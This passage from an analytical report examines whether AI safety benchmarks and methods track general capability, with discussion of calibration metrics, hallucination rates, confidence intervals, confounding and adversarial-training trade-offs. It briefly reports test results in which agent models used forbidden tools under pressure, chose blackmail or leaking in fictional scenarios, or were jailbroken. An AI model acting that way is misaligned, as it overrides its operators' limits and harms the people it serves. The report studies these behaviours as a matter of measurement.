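| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Model C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Model C gives every answer with 100% confidence and is wrong one time in ten, but its Brier score is also much better than A's. C ranks last on root-mean-square calibration error, which is 0.10 for C and 0 for A and B.

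Ordinary differences in accuracy change the Brier score more than ordinary differences in calibration do. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the score's refinement term by 0.03, while removing a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy cuts the score by only 0.01. When models vary widely in knowledge, the Brier score will therefore mostly rank them by knowledge.

The simple version can give a less accurate model a better score when that model's accuracy is below 50%. A model that is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.19, which is better than model A's 0.24. Ren and colleagues used a fuller formula that also scores the probabilities given to the rejected options. With four options and the remaining probability spread evenly, the fuller formula gives the weaker model 0.19 and model A 0.15, so model A ranks ahead.

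Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error over the Brier score. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model, since accuracy then stays roughly constant. The score becomes misleading in comparisons between different models. When a grant reports a better Brier score, an analyst should therefore first check whether the project used the same model throughout.

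Calibration error also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how well a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of open questions correctly, and gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one. It would be far more useful than model A, which is 60% sure of everything, but both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores differ, at 0 and 0.24. Refinement therefore also measures this ability, which matters to anyone deciding when to trust a model. Choosing calibration error for its low correlation with general capabilities means losing that information.

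The low correlation also varies between benchmarks. Calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 38.6% on the medical questions of MedQA. The PIQA figure is above the study's limit for a low correlation. After the team rescaled each model's confidence with a standard adjustment, the correlations became −8.2% for MMLU, −7.0% for PIQA and 31.0% for MedQA. With the same adjustment, the Brier score's correlations were all above 96%. The contrast between the formulas therefore holds, but 20.1% should not be used as the correlation for calibration research in general.

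### Measuring guesses separately from knowledge

Newer benchmarks separate knowledge from caution in a way that is easier to read. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the other main measure is:

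hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't get the full answer. It is related to calibration but cruder, because the model only chooses whether to answer and never states its confidence. A third measure, the net score, is the percentage of answers that are correct minus the percentage that are incorrect. Like the Brier score, it combines knowledge with caution.

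In autumn 2026, the company published results for a revised version without the easiest questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67), which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the 21% of questions it didn't get fully right, it therefore guessed wrong on roughly 57%, which is its hallucination rate. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%.

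A low hallucination rate does not make a small model more useful. Suppose it answered 100 of 1,000 questions correctly and 8% of the rest wrongly. It would give 72 wrong answers, fewer than Fable's 120 or so, but it would also answer 690 fewer questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. So an analyst should look at accuracy alongside the rate, even if only the rate represents the research line.

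The hallucination rate seems only weakly related to general capability. Jackson and colleagues compared the 2025 results with the company's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests, and found that overall intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was only 16% accurate but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently guess less. This evidence consists of charts and examples and doesn't include a rank correlation to compare with those from 2024.

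An analyst could use current results to compute the correlation between the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and general capabilities, but the Intelligence Index already includes that rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the index, and gives the hallucination rate, reversed so that higher is better, a weight of 5%. Comparing the rate with the index would partly compare it with itself, so the analyst should remove both components before ranking the models by capability.

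### How far a shared label can guide the choice

The choice of benchmark matters little if benchmarks with the same label rank models in much the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this with 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, which they grouped by what their creators said they measured. They dropped eight unreliable benchmarks. Among the remaining 48, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, than for safety labels. The difference was 0.38 among the newer half of the models. Many pairs of bias benchmarks, and many pairs that test the refusal of harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero.

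Weak agreement among the safety benchmarks means that an analyst can't swap one bias benchmark for another and expect a similar answer. It doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a property such as bias may have several parts that needn't rise and fall together.

The design of a benchmark often mattered more than its subject. Scores on gender-bias questions tended to correlate more with scores on race questions from the same benchmark than with scores on gender questions from a different one, by an average of 0.72. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also tended to correlate with one another regardless of subject. Once the team accounted for this, benchmarks with the same label no longer correlated more closely than others. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with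 written answers. A funder who compares a multiple-choice safety test with multiple-choice capability tests may therefore find a correlation that comes partly from the format.

Desai and colleagues also compared how strongly benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate with capability benchmarks and with other kinds of safety benchmark. Again ignoring the sign, the correlations with capability benchmarks were stronger on average, but only by 0.04. This agrees in direction with the 2024 study, but such a small margin is weak support for treating all work under these labels as capability research.

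Their analysis of individual answers gives somewhat stronger evidence. For each pair of benchmarks, the team built one statistical model that assumed a single underlying ability and another that assumed two, then tested how well each predicted unseen answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities improved prediction by only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks. The improvement was also 0.012 when they paired ethics benchmarks with capability benchmarks, and 0.016 when they paired unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability benchmarks (with the unsafe-behaviour scores reversed, because they run opposite to capability). It averaged 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label. By this measure, an ethics benchmark has more in common with a capability benchmark than two safety benchmarks with the same label usually have with each other.

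Because labels are a poor guide, an analyst should start with what the grant promised to change and look for a benchmark whose score would move if the project succeeded. This requires reading some of the questions and the scoring rule. For a project on stereotyped assumptions, the ambiguous half of BBQ is a reasonable candidate, unlike the disambiguated half. The analyst should choose the benchmark before looking at the correlations, since anyone who wanted a larger or smaller fairness total could find a benchmark in the table to justify it. Where two benchmarks fit equally well, reporting both results is better than averaging them.

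### Properties without a result

Some research lines have no suitable figure. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) because, they said, these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Their results also omit privacy. Since funders usually include privacy and interpretability in trustworthy AI, their 2024 study can't be used to classify a whole portfolio.

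Desai and colleagues fill part of the gap with two privacy benchmarks. ConfAIde compares a model's judgements about sensitive information with people's judgements, and PersonalInfoLeak asks models for individuals' email addresses. They report that privacy benchmarks have a strong negative correlation with capability, so more capable models tend to do worse, possibly because a model that has memorized more of its training text has more addresses to reveal. But many privacy grants fund ways to train a model on medical or financial records without exposing anyone's data, which neither benchmark tests.

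Interpretability research may not fit the calculation at all. A capabilities correlation requires one safety score for each model, but interpretability researchers often produce tools for examining existing models. A benchmark for such a tool would score how well it explains a model's behaviour, and two tools could score differently on the same model. An analyst should record grants for this work as unmeasured, because entering a correlation of zero would treat missing evidence as evidence that the work is separate from capability.

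## Checking whether the correlation is stable

The capabilities correlation depends on which models are included, even when the benchmark and scoring rule are fixed. When Wang and colleagues extended one comparison from nine models to 20, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.16. This moved the benchmark from high to low under the 2024 study's cutoff, although its questions stayed the same.

A correlation can mislead because it comes from too few models, or because the more capable models also differ from the others in another way, such as how much safety training they had. Adding models helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

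### The margin of error with 26 models

A correlation computed on 26 chat models is an estimate of what an analyst would find in a much larger set of similar models. Fisher's approximation, a standard statistical formula, gives a range for that larger set. The analyst first converts the correlation r to a scale on which the error is about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

With n independent models, the 95% interval runs from z − 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3) to z + 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3). The analyst then converts both ends back to correlations. For r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.424 and the margin is 0.409, so the interval is 0.015 to 0.832 on the z scale, or about 0.01 to 0.68 as correlations.

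A benchmark exactly at Ren and colleagues' 40% cutoff could therefore be almost unrelated to general capability, or as strongly correlated with it as two ordinary capability benchmarks are with each other (67.5% on average). Here are the intervals for some of the study's results, as decimals.

| Benchmark | Correlation | 95% interval for 26 independent models |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
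| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| RuLES Basic | 0.416 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.332 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| GCG | −0.284 | −0.60 to 0.12 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −0.875 | −0.94 to −0.74 |

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the results at the top and bottom of the table, which show that more capable models do better on ANLI and know more about hazardous biology. The results in the middle are much less certain. Discrim-Eval's correlation counts as low, but its true value could be above 0.60, and it can't be distinguished from RuLES Basic's with these data. To narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.10 on either side, an analyst would need roughly 270 independent models.

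Fisher's formula is for correlations between scores. For rank correlations, statisticians often use a slightly wider margin, which would put the lower end of the interval for 0.40 almost at zero.

### Eight developers

These intervals are still too narrow, because the 26 models are not independent. They came from eight developers, and models from one developer usually share training data, design and safety methods. If a table already has seven sizes of Qwen1.5, an eighth adds less information than a model from a new developer would.

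In the extreme case where all models from the same developer were interchangeable, the study would have only eight independent observations, and the interval for MT-Bench would be 0.18 to 0.96 instead of 0.57 to 0.90. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between the two.

A better method is to resample whole groups of models. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belong to 31 families, resampled families to compute their confidence intervals. The analyst draws families at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only eight developers, even this interval is rough, because a few unusual draws can shift it a lot.

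A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time and see how far the correlation moves. In the 2024 data, the most important developer to leave out is Alibaba, whose eight Qwen1.5 models include four of the six with the lowest capabilities scores. Removing all eight would leave 18 models with a narrower spread of capability, and correlations usually weaken when the spread narrows. A drop in the correlation would show that the result depends on very weak models, but it wouldn't prove that anything is odd about Qwen1.5.

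### The same tests with more models

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much the choice of models affects the correlation. They tested up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025, on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had results on AgentDojo.

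The correlation that fell from 0.85 to 0.16 was between MMLU and one R-Judge score, specificity, which is the share of harmless records that a model correctly classifies as harmless. Fisher's approximation would have shown that the 0.85 estimate was imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval for nine independent models is 0.43 to 0.97. For 20 models, the interval around 0.16 is −0.30 to 0.56.

The correlation between two safety benchmarks also changed when more models were included. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. Leaving out one developer's models could also move the 18-model correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

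Running more questions on the same models would probably have done little to steady the correlations. For most of their tests, Wang and colleagues estimated how much a model's score would vary with a different sample of questions. The largest errors were only 13% to 25% of the typical spread between models.

Some correlations were much more stable. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer's models the team left out. An analyst could reasonably call it high for this group of models.

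Wang and colleagues also compared capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA together, with two outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The first, which they call misalignment safety, was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional workplace scenarios. The second was how well it resisted 50 forbidden requests, each presented in three jailbreak formats. They later added newer models and repeated both comparisons.

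| Outcome | First set of models | Expanded set | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safety | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to 0.78 |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to 0.69 |

Both intervals for the change include zero, so the movement could be due to chance, and these figures don't prove that newer models behave differently. They don't show that the correlations are stable either, because the intervals also include large changes.

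The team collected the new models in two batches, and the correlation for misalignment safety differed greatly between them. It was 0.54 among the first six models and 0.01 among the next 13. Before collecting the second batch, the team correctly predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and 0.25, but wrongly predicted that its interval would exclude the original −0.44. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results.

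An analyst who wants to know which of two benchmarks tracks capability more closely should compare them on the same models, which can be more reliable than comparing figures from different studies. Among 20 of the original models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with misalignment safety. The gap of about 1.00 stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer's models the team removed.

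### A correlation near zero

A small correlation needs the same scrutiny as a large one. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether models acting as agents will use a forbidden tool to finish a task. Each of the 5,874 scenarios also offers a permitted tool, but it always returns an error. Up to twelve messages then put increasing pressure on the model, for example by moving a deadline closer. A model's propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool, and its safety score is 100 minus that percentage.

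Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They concluded that capability is largely separate from the tendency to misbehave. But they tested only twelve models from five developers. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be −0.50 to 0.64. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, since Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of the ratings had a correlation of only 62.1% with their own capabilities score.

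The overall figure seems to combine different patterns from different developers. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of scenarios, while its later models o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 did so in 33.2%, 15.8% and 10.5%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 68.0% to 79.0%, with the highest rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the group. The correlation might have been clearly positive with more OpenAI models, and might have stayed near zero or turned negative with more Google models.

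Changing the wording affected the models' scores more than their order. When the team gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's propensity score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Most other models' scores rose too, but the rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is 0.93. In this case, testing a different set of models would probably change the capabilities correlation more than renaming the tool would.

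### When newer models also get more safety work

Even across a large and varied set of models, the correlation can be misleading because of confounding. Developers improve capability and safety at the same time, so newer models may be both more capable and safer even if neither improvement caused the other.

In an invented example, eight models are ranked on capability and on safety, from 1 (lowest) to 8. Models 1 to 4 belong to an older generation. Before training models 5 to 8, their developers adopted a better way of teaching models to refuse harmful requests.

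| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Model 7 | Model 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Safety rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero within each generation but 0.76 across all eight models, close to MT-Bench's figure. The whole correlation comes from the new refusal method, but an analyst who saw only the 0.76 might conclude that refusal improves by itself as models become more capable.

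shash42 raised this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* and also gave an example in the other direction. More capable models now score worse on tests of hazardous knowledge, but the correlation will become positive if developers start removing that knowledge from their newest models. shash42 added that someone could artificially lower a correlation by choosing more models that have had safety treatment.

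adamk accepted the point and added that the team doesn't claim the correlations will hold for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. They are still a reasonable starting point for forecasting which safety problems will persist, but they are much less help to an analyst who wants to know whether past safety grants achieved anything.

Ren and colleagues recommend judging a new safety technique partly by how much it makes safety improve with scale. In the forum discussion, adamk describes the ideal as a training method that links every safety property to capability. If safety researchers succeeded by this standard, the correlations would rise. A high correlation could therefore mean that a problem never needed safety research, or that safety research has already dealt with much of it.

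In government testing, AI models' capabilities and their protection against misuse have improved together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The institute also compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards.

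Companies add these safeguards on purpose, so greater capability is unlikely to be the main reason for such a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute also found that safeguards vary between models and that every system it examined had weaknesses. If an analyst put all these models into one table, the shared upward trend could produce a positive correlation, and the analyst would have to separate the effect of deliberate safety work from that of capability.

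Researchers can sometimes remove part of the confounding by calculation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, giving 100 combinations. Where a model answered general-knowledge questions more accurately, attacks on it succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.47. When the researchers adjusted for each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03. Most of the original relationship therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages.

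The adjusted figure, however, only measures whether a given model is safer in the languages it handles unusually well. Removing each model's average also removes any real tendency for more capable models to be safer, which is what a capabilities correlation is meant to detect. An analyst therefore can't just replace −0.47 with −0.03 and treat the result as free of confounding.

### Comparing models built in the same way

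One remedy is to compare only models of the same class, as adamk suggested. The 2024 study partly did this by separating base models from chat models. Most base models have had little or no training in refusing requests, so the difference between the two groups gives some idea of how later training affects a correlation.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
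| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| TruthfulQA, truth score for written answers | 74.7% | 32.8% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 16.6% | 57.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| GPQA | 80.4% | 77.7% |

HarmBench measures how often a model fails to carry out harmful requests. Among base models, the more capable ones were much less safe by this measure. A likely reason is that a weak model can't write a useful answer to a harmful request even if nothing stops it from trying. Among chat models the correlation was far weaker, as one would expect if refusal training had made some of the capable models safer. The test was the same for both groups, so the 48-point gap between their correlations for human-written jailbreaks must come from the models, from chance, or from both. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole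 gap, because the intervals for the two correlations overlap only slightly and the correlation shifted in the same direction on three other versions of the test.

Training can also strengthen a benchmark's correlation with capability. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions such as writing a set number of words. Scores varied little with capability among base models, but much more among chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. A funder who looked only at the 57.8% might conclude that the skill comes with capability, when the training may have created much of the correlation.

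Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally does not change markedly with base models. This holds for sycophancy, GPQA and the tests of hazardous knowledge, but not for HarmBench or CrowS-Pairs, so an analyst should look up both figures for the benchmark in question.

Separating models by developer is another partial remedy. Six developers had at least four models each in Wang and colleagues' expanded set, and the correlation with capability varied widely from one developer to another.

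| Developer | Models | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Weighted by number of models, these average −0.14 and 0.26. Each developer's figure is very uncertain by itself. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24. But similarly capable models from different developers also differed greatly. On a misalignment scale where 1 is safest, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, although their MMLU and GPQA results were close. The developers' choices are a plausible explanation, though the two tests may have missed a relevant difference in ability.

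Correlations within one developer's models can be confounded in the same way, though to a lesser extent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positive correlations may reflect better safety training in their later models. The cleanest comparison would use models of different sizes that one developer released together and trained in the same way. The eight Qwen1.5 chat models come close, but with eight models the interval around a correlation of 0.40 is −0.42 to 0.86. Groups this uniform are usually too small, so the analyst has to choose between an imprecise estimate and one that may be confounded.

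Newer comparisons between models from the same developer suggest that the correlation is weak on at least one kind of test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's everyday lives, gives each model a capability score and a separate harm score, on which higher is safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 above Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm. Comparing pairs of models can't provide a correlation, but these results show that a large gain in capability can come with almost no gain on the harm score.

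Even if every model in the group has had the same safety training, the correlation shows only what happens when capability rises with that training in place. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had developed the training.

### Dates

Correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes that TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models than they were by 2024, and predicts the same change for sycophancy. The 2024 figures describe downloadable models from that period, so an analyst assessing a grant made in 2026 should not assume that the figures still hold.

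Broad patterns may last longer than individual correlations. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and report that their main findings, about how whole categories of benchmark relate to one another, held in both groups. This is some evidence that benchmark comparisons keep some value across model generations, but it doesn't guarantee that any single benchmark's correlation with capabilities will stay stable.

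### Checks to run before using a figure

- Count the developers as well as the models, and calculate the interval by resampling whole developers. If the interval includes the cutoff, record the result as undecided.
- Leave out each developer in turn and report the lowest and highest correlations. Note whether the spread of capability also narrowed.
- Give the models' release dates and compute the correlation separately for the older and newer halves. If it is high only when the two halves are together, look for a change in safety training between them.
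- Repeat the calculation on models with the same training recipe, and keep base and chat models apart. If too few models share a recipe, state that the correlation may partly reflect earlier safety work.

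## Testing whether the method itself raises performance

Even a stable capabilities correlation describes finished models, while a grant usually pays for a method. To find out what a method does, researchers train the same model on the same data with and without it, and measure safety and capability both times. Most of the cases below involve image classifiers from 2018 to 2021. Some robustness methods raised overall accuracy, some lowered it, and a few greatly improved robustness while barely changing accuracy.

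### How the test works

The comparison gives two numbers:

safety gain = safety score with the method − safety score without it

capability spillover = capability score with the method − capability score without it

Either number can be positive, negative or zero, whatever the correlation across models.

If the method takes extra computing, the untreated model, or control, should get the same amount, because longer training can raise accuracy by itself. Results also vary by chance, so researchers should train each version several times from different random starting points. A funder who cares about general capability would want the capability score to cover many tasks, but most of these studies measured accuracy on only one kind of task.

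### Adversarial training, for and against accuracy

In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each picture that most confuses the network, and the network then learns from the altered pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy networks lose from this training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Attack strength in the table is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

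| Attack strength | Ordinary accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.20% → 89.64% | 0.99% → 69.92% |
| 4 | 92.20% → 86.54% | 0.08% → 57.79% |
| 8 | 92.20% → 79.57% | 0.00% → 41.93% |

At the lowest strength, the network lost less than three points of ordinary accuracy and gained 69 points under attack. At the highest, it lost almost 13 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 42 under attack. Mixing unaltered photographs into the training at that strength raised ordinary accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%. The loss of ordinary accuracy also depended on the task. On handwritten digits, training against a weak attack raised accuracy under attack from 29.45% to 95.05% and left ordinary accuracy at about 99.3%. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training pictures, adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy, mainly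 on digits.

They also proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid the trade-off. In their invented dataset, one strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and a large number of weak features each give a slight hint. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse all the hints at once. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most:

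δ × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 19δ

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy scores at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not change this.

Researchers dispute whether real photographs resemble this dataset. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that pictures of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". If so, the losses in the table come from the training methods used at the time, and research funded by a later grant might remove them.

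Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same technique of training on altered pictures to raise accuracy on ordinary ones. They suspected that earlier attempts had lost accuracy because the layers that rescale the network's internal signals averaged over both kinds of picture, which produce different statistics inside the network. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind of picture its own rescaling layers and discards the layers for altered pictures after training.

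On EfficientNet-B7, a leading classifier of the time, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A from 37.7% to 44.7%. The corruption score, where lower is better, improved from 59.4 to 52.9. With a larger network, ImageNet accuracy reached 85.5%, a record for a classifier without extra training data. A technique developed for defence had therefore improved ordinary image recognition, which is a clear case of capability spillover. The robustness tests used corrupted, difficult and stylised pictures but no deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether AdvProp keeps the protection that adversarial training was meant to provide.

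Spillover also depended on the network. At one attack strength, ordinary adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points but raised EfficientNet-B7's by 0.6. AdvProp raised both, by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Xie and colleagues found that larger EfficientNets generally gained more, so a grant holder who tested only a small network could have missed most of the effect.

These gains took a lot of computing. With a five-step attack, each training step needs about seven passes through the network, five to alter the pictures and one each to learn from the original and altered versions. Ordinary training needs only one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when researchers cut AdvProp's training to use no more computing than ordinary training, its accuracy dropped to 66.8%, far below the original method's. They then redesigned it to keep the benefits with less computing. Part of the original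 gain may therefore have come from extra computing that the control did not receive.

### When the capability measure decides the answer

A method can lower one measure of capability and raise another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to a new task. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, then adapted both kinds to twelve other image datasets, including aircraft, birds, food and flowers.

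For one network design, adversarial training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%. But after adaptation to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained, or robust, network was 97.27% accurate, compared with 96.08% for the ordinary one. When whole networks were retrained for each new task, the best robust networks were about 0.75 points more accurate than the best ordinary ones, on average across the twelve datasets. When only a simple classifier was trained on top of a fixed network, the average advantage was about five points, mostly because of very large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

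An analyst would record a large loss in capability using ImageNet accuracy, but a gain using performance on new tasks. The second measure is closer to general capability because it covers many tasks. However, the best level of robustness differed between tasks, and for most of them it was much lower than for CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues chose that level with one set of training runs and measured accuracy with another, so lucky runs don't explain the advantage. The results are still for the robust network best suited to each task, and a single robust network would probably do less well across all twelve.

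Adversarial training tended to help in language tasks. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied it to models that had already learned from large amounts of text and were now learning specific tasks. A program can't change a word as gradually as a pixel, so FreeLB alters the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It raised the overall score of BERT-base, an early language model, on the GLUE tests of language understanding from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

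To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues searched for the alteration that most increased a model's loss, a measure of its error. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large on three GLUE tasks. The model must judge whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC.

| Task | Task score, without → with | Largest increase in loss, without → with |
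|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.69 → 89.21 | 0.00051 → 0.00030 |
| CoLA | 69.91 → 71.40 | 0.00061 → 0.00014 |
| MRPC | 91.67 → 91.17 | 0.0102 → 0.0036 |

Robustness improved on all three tasks and capability on two. Chance matters at this scale, since five ordinary training runs on RTE had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The robustness result also covers only changes inside the model, so it suggests, but doesn't establish, that FreeLB would help against an attacker who can only type different words.

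DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded FreeLB through GARD, its programme on defending AI against attack. An analyst adding up public spending who knew only that adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 would wrongly expect FreeLB to reduce general capabilities rather than improve them.

### Large robustness gains with small changes in accuracy

The blur grant from the first section could have paid for a method like AugMix. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) made several altered copies of each training picture by rotating it, shifting it or reducing its colours, and blended them with the original. During training, they also penalised the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same picture. They left out blur, noise and any other operation resembling the damage in the test, so blurred pictures appeared only in testing.

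ResNet-50's scores on the four kinds of blur fell from 82 to 70 for defocus, 90 to 80 for frosted glass, 84 to 66 for motion and 80 to 66 for zoom. The next table compares the overall robustness results with ordinary accuracy. It also includes PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a later method that blends training pictures with fractals and with images that interpretability researchers generated to show what parts of a network respond to.

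| Method and data | Error on clean pictures | Robustness measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10 (average of four networks) | 5.4% → 5.1% | Error on corrupted pictures: 29.0% → 12.5% |
| AugMix, ImageNet | 23.9% → 22.4% | Corruption score: 80.6 → 68.4 |
| PixMix, ImageNet | 23.9% → 22.6% | Corruption score: 78.2 → 65.8 |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix cut errors on corrupted pictures by more than half and hardly changed accuracy on clean ones. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet, where AdvProp's gain of 0.7 points was enough to set a record. Some of AugMix's gain may come from longer training. Hendrycks and colleagues specify 180 passes through the data for AugMix and for AutoAugment, a method that searches for useful alterations, and these two had the lowest clean error in the comparison.

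The PixMix experiments happen to include a control for accuracy. Cutout, a method that hides a square patch of each training picture, had the same 22.6% error on clean photographs as PixMix, but its corruption score was 76.9, against 65.8 for PixMix (lower is better). Better general recognition therefore can't explain most of PixMix's gain in robustness.

Researchers can shift the balance between accuracy and robustness even within one method. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried PixMix on CIFAR-100 with ordinary photographs from the internet as the added pictures, error was 19.6% on clean pictures and 34.5% on corrupted ones. With the fractals and generated images, the figures were 20.3% and 30.5%. A team's choice of added pictures would therefore depend on whether it was rewarded for accuracy or robustness.

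### Calibration

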